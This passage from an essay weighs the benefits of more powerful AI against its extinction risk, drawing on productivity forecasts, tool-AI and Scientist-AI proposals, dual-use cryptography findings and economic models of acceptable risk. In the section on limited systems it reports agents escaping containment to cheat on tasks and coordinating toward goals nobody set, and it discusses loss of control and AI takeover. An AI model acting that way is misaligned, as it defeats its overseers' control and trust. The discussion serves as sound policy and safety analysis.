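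*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes the effects of adding equipment and of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

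Slow adoption may explain much of this. In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman said that perhaps 10% of companies have found ways to use AI that make them much more productive. He said most have not used it on any real scale, and some have become less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it.

### Low and high forecasts

Furman expects annual growth in American labour productivity to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and rejects the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine. After 20 years, an hour's work would produce about 22% more than it would have at the old rate. That gain would be large by historical standards but would fall far short of Musk's age of abundance.

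RAND, an American research institute, gives a higher estimate. It ran many simulations of two worlds, one in which AI only assists workers and one in which it can replace them completely. GDP grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second world. Extremely fast growth in some simulations raised that average, and the median difference was 2.6 points. At the median, the second world's economy would be about two-thirds larger than the first's after 20 years.

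RAND presents its result as an upper bound and assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully. Anyone weighing benefits against risks would therefore have to discount the figure for the chance that they fail. Most models of how much risk to accept also give higher incomes less weight than longer lives, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich.

### The "dream scenario" for poor countries

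The same amount of money matters far more to poor people. GDP per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better, AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He presents this as a goal and says it will not happen by default.

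He says such growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5 to 10 years, but it would probably take slightly longer. Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so income per person would grow by about 17% a year. It would reach roughly $9,700 after ten years and China's $13,000 after about twelve.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. The East Asian economies that Amodei cites as a precedent grew by about 10% a year. Guyana has grown by more than 20% a year since 2020, but it has fewer than a million people and had just begun pumping oil from a huge offshore field.

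Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, citing corruption, weak institutions and governments that may not want an AI's advice. He guesses that around half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some advances would need few clinics. One dose of a lasting malaria vaccine could replace repeated treatment, and scientists might wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease by releasing some with a gene that spreads through the wild population.

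### Why the gains might not reach poor countries

Evidence from Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, gives some support to this hope. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. In a sample of visits that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients did not report significantly better health afterwards, though most people who visit such clinics recover anyway. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and Penda already had computers, electronic records and staff to train the users.

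About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and nearly a billion people in poorer countries depend on clinics with unreliable power or none. Without power, staff cannot keep vaccines cold or run a scanner, let alone an AI system. Solar panels and batteries can power a single clinic, but somebody has to pay for them and repair them.

High prices have delayed access to medicines before. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient a year. Indian manufacturers offered a version for about $350 a year in 2001, but several more years passed before donors paid for treatment on a large scale, and millions of people died in the meantime. The wait can be shorter. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, cost about $28,000 a year when American regulators approved it in June 2025. Within months, manufacturers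 had agreed to sell copies for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027.

AI that reads scans is most valuable where there are hardly any radiologists, but a shortage of other skilled staff can limit its benefit. The Swedish women whose cancers it helped to find also had surgeons, cancer drugs and a health service to pay for them. In a district without those, an earlier diagnosis might change very little.

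Job losses could do the most lasting damage. The East Asian economies grew quickly by exporting goods made by low-wage workers. If robots in rich countries could make the same goods more cheaply, today's poor countries could not follow that path. East Asia's growth would then no longer be a precedent for the growth AI is supposed to bring. Amodei mentions the danger for countries that have not yet industrialised, but offers no solution. Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing. Cheap automated sewing would lower the price of shirts everywhere, but millions of Bangladeshi workers could lose their wages.

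## Whether the benefits need more powerful AI

Some of the best ways to improve energy, water and health need no further progress in AI. Utilities could save power with existing software, and cheaper loans would help many desalination plants more than better membranes would. Premise 3 concerns the gains that do need more capable AI than today's.

### Counting only the additional benefit

The additional benefit of continued development is the part of a benefit that would not arrive, or would arrive later, if nobody built more capable AI:

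additional benefit = benefit with continued development − benefit without it.

The amount to subtract is easy to underestimate. It includes everything people could still do with existing AI, the specialised tools they could go on building, and ordinary progress in laboratories and factories. Solar panels, for example, will probably keep getting cheaper even if no one builds a superintelligence.

Suppose advanced AI produced a malaria vaccine in 2036 that human researchers would otherwise have produced in 2046, and that the vaccine prevented 500,000 deaths a year. By 2100 it would have prevented 32 million deaths, compared with 27 million if it had arrived in 2046. AI's contribution would be the 5 million deaths prevented in the ten extra years. Crediting AI with all 32 million would overstate its contribution more than sixfold.

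Five million deaths is still an enormous loss, and a vaccine that arrives in 2046 cannot help someone who dies of malaria in 2040. The additional benefit could also be larger than this estimate, because an early discovery can speed up others. If human scientists could never learn to slow ageing without AI, the whole benefit of slower ageing would be additional. But it is very hard to know in advance which discoveries they could never make without it.

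### The kinds of AI behind the results so far

Most AI used in science and engineering so far falls into three groups. Specialised controllers read a machine's sensors and choose its settings. Predictive models take data, such as a protein's sequence or a breast scan, and return an estimate. General research agents read papers, write programs, run other software and decide what to try next.

| Application | Kind of AI | Result so far |
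|---|---|---|
| Holding a tokamak plasma | Specialised controller | Worked on a real tokamak |
| Cooling buildings | Specialised controller | Measured energy savings |
| Breast screening | Predictive model | More cancers found in a large trial |
| Protein shapes (AlphaFold) | Predictive model | Quick, cheap predictions |
| Filter membranes | Predictive models and a search program | Four of seven recipes worked well |
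| Protein binders | General agents running specialised programs | Worked on 14 of 15 targets in the laboratory |
| Enzyme search | General agents | Function still unknown |
| Open mathematical problems | General models | Hundreds of results |

AI's effects on real plasmas, electricity bills and patients have come mostly from controllers and predictive models. One exception is the tool in Nairobi's clinics, which runs on a general language model but only comments on a clinician's notes. General systems have done their best work in mathematics, which doesn't require waiting for experiments.

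The success of specialised systems is a good reason to doubt that AI must be general to be useful, but it is weak evidence about the future. AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020 and the tokamak controller in 2022, while agents that can carry out research are much newer. Specialised systems also tend to succeed where there are already many examples, a good simulator or a clear way to score the answer. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on alloys inside a working fusion plant, and someone would have to plan the experiments to create one.

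Every system in the table already exists, so none of them directly supports premise 3. The best evidence for it is the speed of progress in mathematics. The AI of mid-2025 could solve olympiad problems, but it probably could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, however cleverly people used it. Stronger models proved it in November 2026. Biology and materials science may also have problems just out of reach for today's AI, though solving them would usually take experiments as well.

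### The case for stopping at limited systems

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. He thinks people can get most of the benefits from limited systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. What he calls "tool AI" may have one or two of these properties, but not all three. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, is superb at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

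He would enforce the limit by capping the computing power companies use to train and run AI, and by imposing strict legal liability on anyone who builds a system with all three properties. Tools with some autonomy would need a safety guarantee, meaning a figure for the chance of failure and good reason to believe it.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that the world "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools. He would rather give nuclear physicists better instruments than replace them. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But if some great benefit turns out to need AGI, people could still build it once they knew how to do so safely, whereas nobody could reverse an existential catastrophe. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for people too old or ill to wait.

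Aguirre's limit has become harder to apply since he wrote about it. The best AI agents can complete a day's skilled work alone and cover most subjects, and AI has now solved a mathematical problem that had been open since 1859. A strict reading of the limit might rule out some existing systems as well as future ones.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects mainly to agents. In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, wrote that agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had worked together towards goals nobody had specified. He launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 to build an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

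Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and could only answer questions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would average over all the plausible theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a document claimed that a drug works, the system would treat the claim as something a person wrote and separately estimate how likely it is to be true.

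Scientist AI could also help plan research by looking for the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − expected uncertainty after it.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which is right. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it won't help tell them apart. If a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, either result will leave one theory 90% likely. That reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. People would run the chosen experiment, and the system would then revise its theories.

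In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument that such a system would probably be safe. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible systems would do this, and that training would not favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The proof relies on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous systems are. The design also needs a way to turn ordinary text into suitable data, and the paper gives requirements for this but no finished method. Nobody yet knows whether Scientist AI would be as good at science as the agents Bengio wants it to replace.

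Bengio and his co-authors are also not really arguing for an end to AI development. They think narrow AI might be enough for most research "for now", but a full Scientist AI would be more capable than today's systems, and they hope it could help people build superintelligence safely. They therefore accept that stronger AI could bring further benefits, and mainly dispute that it has to be an agent.

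The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

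The introduction to the statement acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", so people can sign it while accepting premises 1 and 2. The statement would still allow companies to build AI that matches good human researchers, which could deliver much of what Amodei and Hassabis promise. It does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

### What limited systems might miss

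Specialised tools still need people to build and use them. In the membrane study, for example, researchers had to collect the data and spot the models' mistakes. A better tool makes each researcher faster, but it doesn't add researchers to a disease that only five specialists study. Aguirre replies that the world has millions of talented people whom AI can help. That is convincing for cancer, but less so for a disease that only a few laboratories study. General agents could serve as extra researchers there, although somebody would still have to pay for the experiments.

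The work on protein binders shows how a general system can make specialised tools more useful without replacing them. The Claude models took over tasks normally done by the scientists who use protein design programs.

General systems can also work on problems that nobody built them for. AlphaFold cannot look for flaws in an encryption scheme, but versions of Claude have proved theorems, designed proteins and found new attacks on ciphers. General systems may even find problems that nobody assigned. The enzyme search is the closest example, but it is a weak one because how much people guided it is disputed. The risk is that an agent that can choose its own problems may also choose goals its developers never intended.

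Keeping a tool from becoming an agent is also hard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do this without a person. They suggest using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, but say that society would also need laws and treaties.

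Competition would also make the line harder to maintain. If one company let its AI order experiments and got results in a week, a rival that waited a month for human approval would be tempted to stop asking for it. Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a fixed cap on computing power would allow stronger systems each year. Limits can still be useful despite these difficulties. Governments regulate medicines even though the boundary between medicines and food supplements is unclear.

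Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for some benefits than for others. Better breast screening and grid management mainly need wider use of existing AI, and even a superintelligence could not make desalination use much less energy than the best available equipment already does. The case for more powerful AI is strongest for problems such as fusion materials and ageing, where data is scarce and progress has been slow. Even there, much of the additional benefit may be getting the same discoveries sooner.

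### Why the same capability helps and harms

AI that makes more discoveries will also find more ways to do damage. Gene therapists want to know how to make viruses that evade the immune system and carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells, but the same knowledge could help someone make a disease more dangerous. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning people can use it for both good and harm.

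Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Evo 2, a predictive model of DNA, was trained on about 128,000 genomes, but its developers excluded viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. As they had hoped, the model was very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released it publicly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily undo the precaution with further training. Evo 2 is a specialised model, nothing like AGI, so stopping at tool AI would not remove this danger.

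Even experts can fail to foresee dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release energy equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because a form of lithium they had thought inert turned into extra fuel. Nielsen fears that superintelligence could uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while defences would still depend on slow-moving institutions. He grants that logic alone cannot settle whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm. The fall in child deaths over the past two centuries suggests it has done more good so far, but one sufficiently destructive discovery could reverse that.

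Cryptography provides a recent example of dual use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Many cryptographic systems rely on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but recovering them from the result can take too long to be practical. A shortcut for solving such a problem could let an attacker read private messages or forge signatures.

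The companies did not say which methods were affected and are keeping their techniques secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

Whether finding a cryptographic weakness does more good than harm depends partly on when it happens. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate and no working system depended on it, so the discovery was almost entirely helpful. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought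 this could be the perfect time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing new ones.

The weaknesses announced in December are more dangerous because they affect methods already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, but American and British authorities have set a target of early 2031 for the wider change, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Adversaries of the United States are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, the report adds, so switching will not protect messages they have already copied.

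The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. This is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but a weaker one against a halt by everyone, because adversaries might also need AI this capable to find them. The early warning is extremely valuable if a hostile government would have found the weaknesses in 2028 anyway, but if nobody would have found them for another 30 years without such AI, the discovery has mainly created urgent repair work.

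## How much risk higher incomes and longer lives could justify

Premise 4 compares higher incomes and longer lives with a chance that everyone dies. Economists make a smaller version of this comparison when they advise governments on road safety or pollution. They look at how much money people want in return for taking a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing them, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million.

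In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 40 more years, so $10 million works out at $250,000 for each year. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, a ratio Jones writes as *v*.

### When to stop

Jones imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but it also carries a chance *δ* of human extinction. *δ* is a hazard, meaning the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of surviving *T* years is

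S(*T*) = exp(−*δT*).

At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is exp(−0.4), or about 67%.

One more year of AI raises consumption by *g*. It also costs *δ* × *v*, the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the life that people would lose. Society should go on while *g* is larger, and stop when the two are equal:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *c* is consumption per person, which appears in the rule because the value of a life-year changes as people get richer. The rule does not depend on the size of the population, since everyone shares both the gain and the danger. It also does not depend on the length of the future, because both the extra income and the loss of life would extend over every later year.

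Jones sets the growth rate *g* at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. With *v* at 6, a hazard of 1% a year is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from growth, so society should start using the AI. A hazard of 2% is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should not start. The dividing line is a hazard of 10/6, or about 1.7% a year.

### How quickly money loses its value

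A society that starts developing advanced AI should stop once it is rich enough. Extra money matters less to rich people, but they have just as much life to lose, so *v* rises with consumption. If the hazard is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's American consumption is 1 and being dead counts as zero, the well-being (or utility) from consuming *c* is

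6 + ln *c* with log utility, and 7 − 1/*c* with γ = 2.

The value of a life-year is then 6 + ln *c* with log utility and 7*c* − 1 with γ = 2. It reaches 10 after consumption rises about 55-fold with log utility, but after a rise of only 57% with γ = 2.

| γ | Hazard per year | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
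| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

With log utility and a 1% hazard, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Americans have become about 18 times richer since 1870. If the hazard were 2%, the same society would refuse to use the AI at all. Nobody can measure the hazard accurately enough to tell those two cases apart, so the log-utility model gives very little practical guidance.

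Most estimates of γ, from studies of how people save and take financial risks, are above 1. But a person's attitude to losing some savings may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should take.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

When γ is 2, an average American's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, because a six-in-seven chance of a utility of 7 has the same expected value as a certain utility of 6.

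Jones's fuller model assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year even without advanced AI, so ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain. In this model, society takes the extinction risk once, at the start, and the table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
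| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, going from fast growth to infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, but doubling the human lifespan raises it greatly. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Extinction also takes away years of life, so people can weigh the gain directly against the loss. Jones counts each year as worth slightly less than the one before. On his figures, doubling the lifespan raises the discounted total from 50 years to about 67. A three-in-four chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50 years, so longer life alone would justify an extinction risk of about 25%.

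Doubling the lifespan is a very bold assumption, however. Jones describes it as halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in his model because everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. In real populations, the risk rises steeply with age, so halving it would add only about eight years. For someone with 40 years left, eight more would justify a risk of at most 8/48, or 17%, if every year counted equally. Curing cancer would add less than three years and justify a risk of less than 7%. Jones does not make these rough calculations, but they suggest that even modest medical progress could justify more risk than a large rise in income. Bostrom also bases his case for accepting some risk on life expectancy.

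The results also depend on how much the distant future counts. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that later years count almost fully, the extinction risk worth taking for infinite wealth falls from 7% to 3% with γ at 2. If lifespans also double, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction for any benefit. The figure is so high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later year, and counts the welfare of people not yet born.

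### What free energy would be worth

Jones does not apply his model to energy. The estimate that follows is a separate calculation using his utility curves. It takes a generous case in which advanced AI makes all energy free and this raises everyone's consumption once, by 10%. The break-even extinction risk *δ* is the one that makes the gamble worth exactly as much as staying put:

(1 − *δ*) × *u*(1.1) = *u*(1).

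Today's utility *u*(1) is 6. With log utility, a 10% rise in consumption increases this to 6.095, which gives a break-even risk of 1.56%. With γ at 2, the same rise increases it to 6.091, which gives 1.49%. Free energy on this scale would therefore justify an extinction risk of about 1.5%, or one in 67. The two results are close because the utility curves differ much less over small gains than over huge ones.

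The 10% is roughly the share of the economy that the world spends on energy in an expensive year. If energy became free, people could spend that money on other things, so consumption would rise by about that share. The same reasoning applies to Jones's example of unlimited software, which would make Americans only about 2% richer.

The World Economic Forum's *Climate change* (2022) put the world's energy bill for 2022 at more than $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP. But prices were unusually high that year, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the IEA's *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions* (2024), consumers spent nearly 20% more on energy in 2022 than their average over the previous five years. The IEA's *Household Energy Affordability* (2026) reports that household bills have since fallen from that peak.

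Estimates for other years vary widely. DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook* (2022) gives a share of 3.4% for 2021. Mining Weekly's *Energy costs set to reach record 13% of global GDP this year* cites a consultancy that put the share at 6.5% for 2021 and forecast more than 13% for 2022. A share of 3.4% would lower the break-even risk to about 0.5%, and 13% would raise it to almost 2%.

The biggest omission is the growth that free energy could cause. It would make aluminium, synthetic fuel and water for crops cheaper, and people would find uses for energy that are too expensive today. Jones and Tonetti model a similar feedback in automation, in which machines help produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If free energy also permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, Jones's fuller model would give a break-even risk of about 2% with γ at 2, and about 8% with log utility. Replacing coal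 and oil with clean energy would also prevent deaths from air pollution, and longer lives count for far more than money in these models.

Other omissions make free energy look more valuable than it would be. Fusion plants are expensive to build, so their power would not be free. People would also get richer without free energy, so an extra 10% would matter less to them. Allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year cuts the break-even risk to about 0.7% with γ at 2. If the world without advanced AI got free energy 20 years later, only those 20 years would count as a benefit of AI, and the original 1.5% would fall to about 0.5%.

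### Why poorer people might accept more risk

An extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, so a poor person might reasonably accept a greater risk to earn it. Suppose someone consumes $2,000 a year, a twentieth of the American average. With log utility, a year of life is worth about three years of consumption to that person, compared with six to the average American. In exchange for income growth of 10% a year, the poorer person could accept a yearly risk of death of up to 3.3% (10% divided by three), twice the American's limit.

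With γ at 2, the difference is larger. Someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and could accept a hazard of 4%. But this utility function cannot describe the world's poorest people. It makes utility negative below one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that people living on less were better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living.

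Poorer people's greater willingness to take risks also depends on their receiving the gains. If the income of the person living on $2,000 grew by only 3% a year because of AI, the acceptable hazard would fall to 1%, below the American's 1.7%. If AI did not benefit that person, no extinction risk would be worth taking. Poor countries have the most to gain from advanced AI, but their people have little influence over how companies in California build it.

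### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk can be worth taking and still be worth reducing first. Suppose someone would accept a 4% chance of death for a large reward. If they could halve that chance by giving up a small part of the reward, they would be foolish not to.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He begins by noting that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is $85,000.

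How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

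Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was tiny or the money would do little good. In the main case, for example, safety spending would be a waste if the risk were only 0.1%.

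All these figures leave out future generations. Counting just one future generation the same size as today's population raises the best amount to spend in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%. In a talk in May 2026, Jones suggested a much smaller sum, about $100 billion a year or a third of 1% of American GDP, and called it "easy to justify".

The weakest part of this argument is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. A tenth of GDP could not all be spent well on safety research next year, because too few people know how to do that research. AI systems might help fill the gap, but that would mean trusting them with the work meant to keep them safe.

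### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result than Jones's. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity choosing between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the most important decisions and the economy grows much faster, perhaps by 30% a year, because slow human decisions no longer hold it back. But if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once.

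With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would choose the AI only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit would be 45%.

The 0.28% limit is unreliable because it depends on a very high value for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that an average American could survive on about a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else the same raises the planner's limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

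Growiec and Prettner are right that the shape of the utility curve matters a great deal, but their planner's extreme caution comes largely from an implausible value of life. They also estimate that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That estimate is less affected by this problem because it uses log utility, which makes a life-year worth about 11 years of consumption.

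### Invented risks and average people

Jones calls his hazards of 1% and 2% a year "completely made up" and chose them to show how the model works. Real estimates are not much better founded. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With γ at 2, a 5% risk is slightly too high to be justified by 10% growth alone, but far below the limit if lifespans also double. Whether a given risk is justified can therefore depend on how much medical progress a person expects.

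Some risk estimates are far higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that there is a 75% chance people irreversibly lose control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. That is a hazard of about 0.92 a year, more than 90 times Jones's lower figure. Only one case in Jones's table, infinite wealth with almost log utility, could justify such a risk.

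Estimating AI's benefits and dangers separately is also misleading, because combining the growth expected from a superintelligence with the risk expected from a chatbot makes the gamble look much better than it is. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be an existential threat. Someone who expects only modest AI can reasonably assume a tiny risk, but should then assume modest growth too.

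A few company heads and political leaders, rather than a planner, will probably make the real decision, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. An AI company would keep much of the profit from success, while the rest of humanity would suffer nearly all the harm from a catastrophe. Competition makes this worse. If each company believes that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, stopping seems to mean giving up the profit without making anyone much safer. All of them could then take a gamble that none would choose for the world as a whole.

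These models use an average person, which leaves out differences in who benefits and how much risk people will accept. Average growth of 10% a year could mean 20% for half the population and nothing for the rest, who would be risking their lives for no gain. People with the same income also differ in how much risk they want to take. A 25-year-old with a new baby and an 80-year-old with heart disease could disagree about the same gamble without either being wrong.

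Because Jones's model treats society as one person, it also gives the same weight to a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of people and a 10% chance of extinction. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but survivors of the first disaster could have children and rebuild. Many people consider extinction much worse for that reason, and Jones accepts that their view would lower the risks worth taking.

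*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes the risk of dying alone from the risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person who faces a 1% yearly chance of each should discount the future by about 2% a year. Someone who cares equally about descendants can ignore the first risk if births replace deaths, but not the second, because extinction leaves no descendants. Growiec and Prettner reach the strange conclusion that the more likely extinction seems, the less the future counts, and so the less reason people have to invest in preventing extinction.

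The conclusion holds best for dangers that the investment cannot remove. If an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth in 20 years, making AI safer would protect only those 20 years. But when people can reduce a danger, a greater danger can justify spending more. In Jones's main case, raising the risk from AI from 1% to 2% increases the best amount to spend from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP a year.

Most of these calculations also compare developing AI now with never developing it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research can still lower the risk, and to ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking only once waiting no longer helps.

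## How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying in the meantime, including some whom advanced AI might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long a delay is justified despite these deaths. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

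### An operation for a fatal disease

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live without a bypass operation, which could kill him but could also give him many more years. Similarly, people are already dying without superintelligence, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

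Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

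(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below 97%.

The acceptable risk falls quickly when the gain is smaller. For 20 extra years, Bostrom calculates a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. By the same rule, the limit for one extra year would be 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%.

Energy and water would justify risks closer to 2.4% than to 97%. If clean water for everyone prevented one death in 50, it would raise life expectancy in this model by about 2% and justify a risk of 2%. Even that figure is too high, because existing equipment could supply the water. The estimate based on Jones's model is similar, with free energy justifying a risk of about 1.5%. Bostrom's 97% depends on radical life extension, so it can't be used to defend AI whose main achievement would be cheap fusion.

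### When more waiting stops helping

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion every year, so that after *t* years it is

P(*t*) = p₀ × exp(−*rt*),

where p₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate of safety progress. He writes m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ for the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). The average person's remaining life is then

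E(*t*) = (1 − exp(−m₀*t*))/m₀ + exp(−m₀*t*) × (1 − P(*t*))/m₁.

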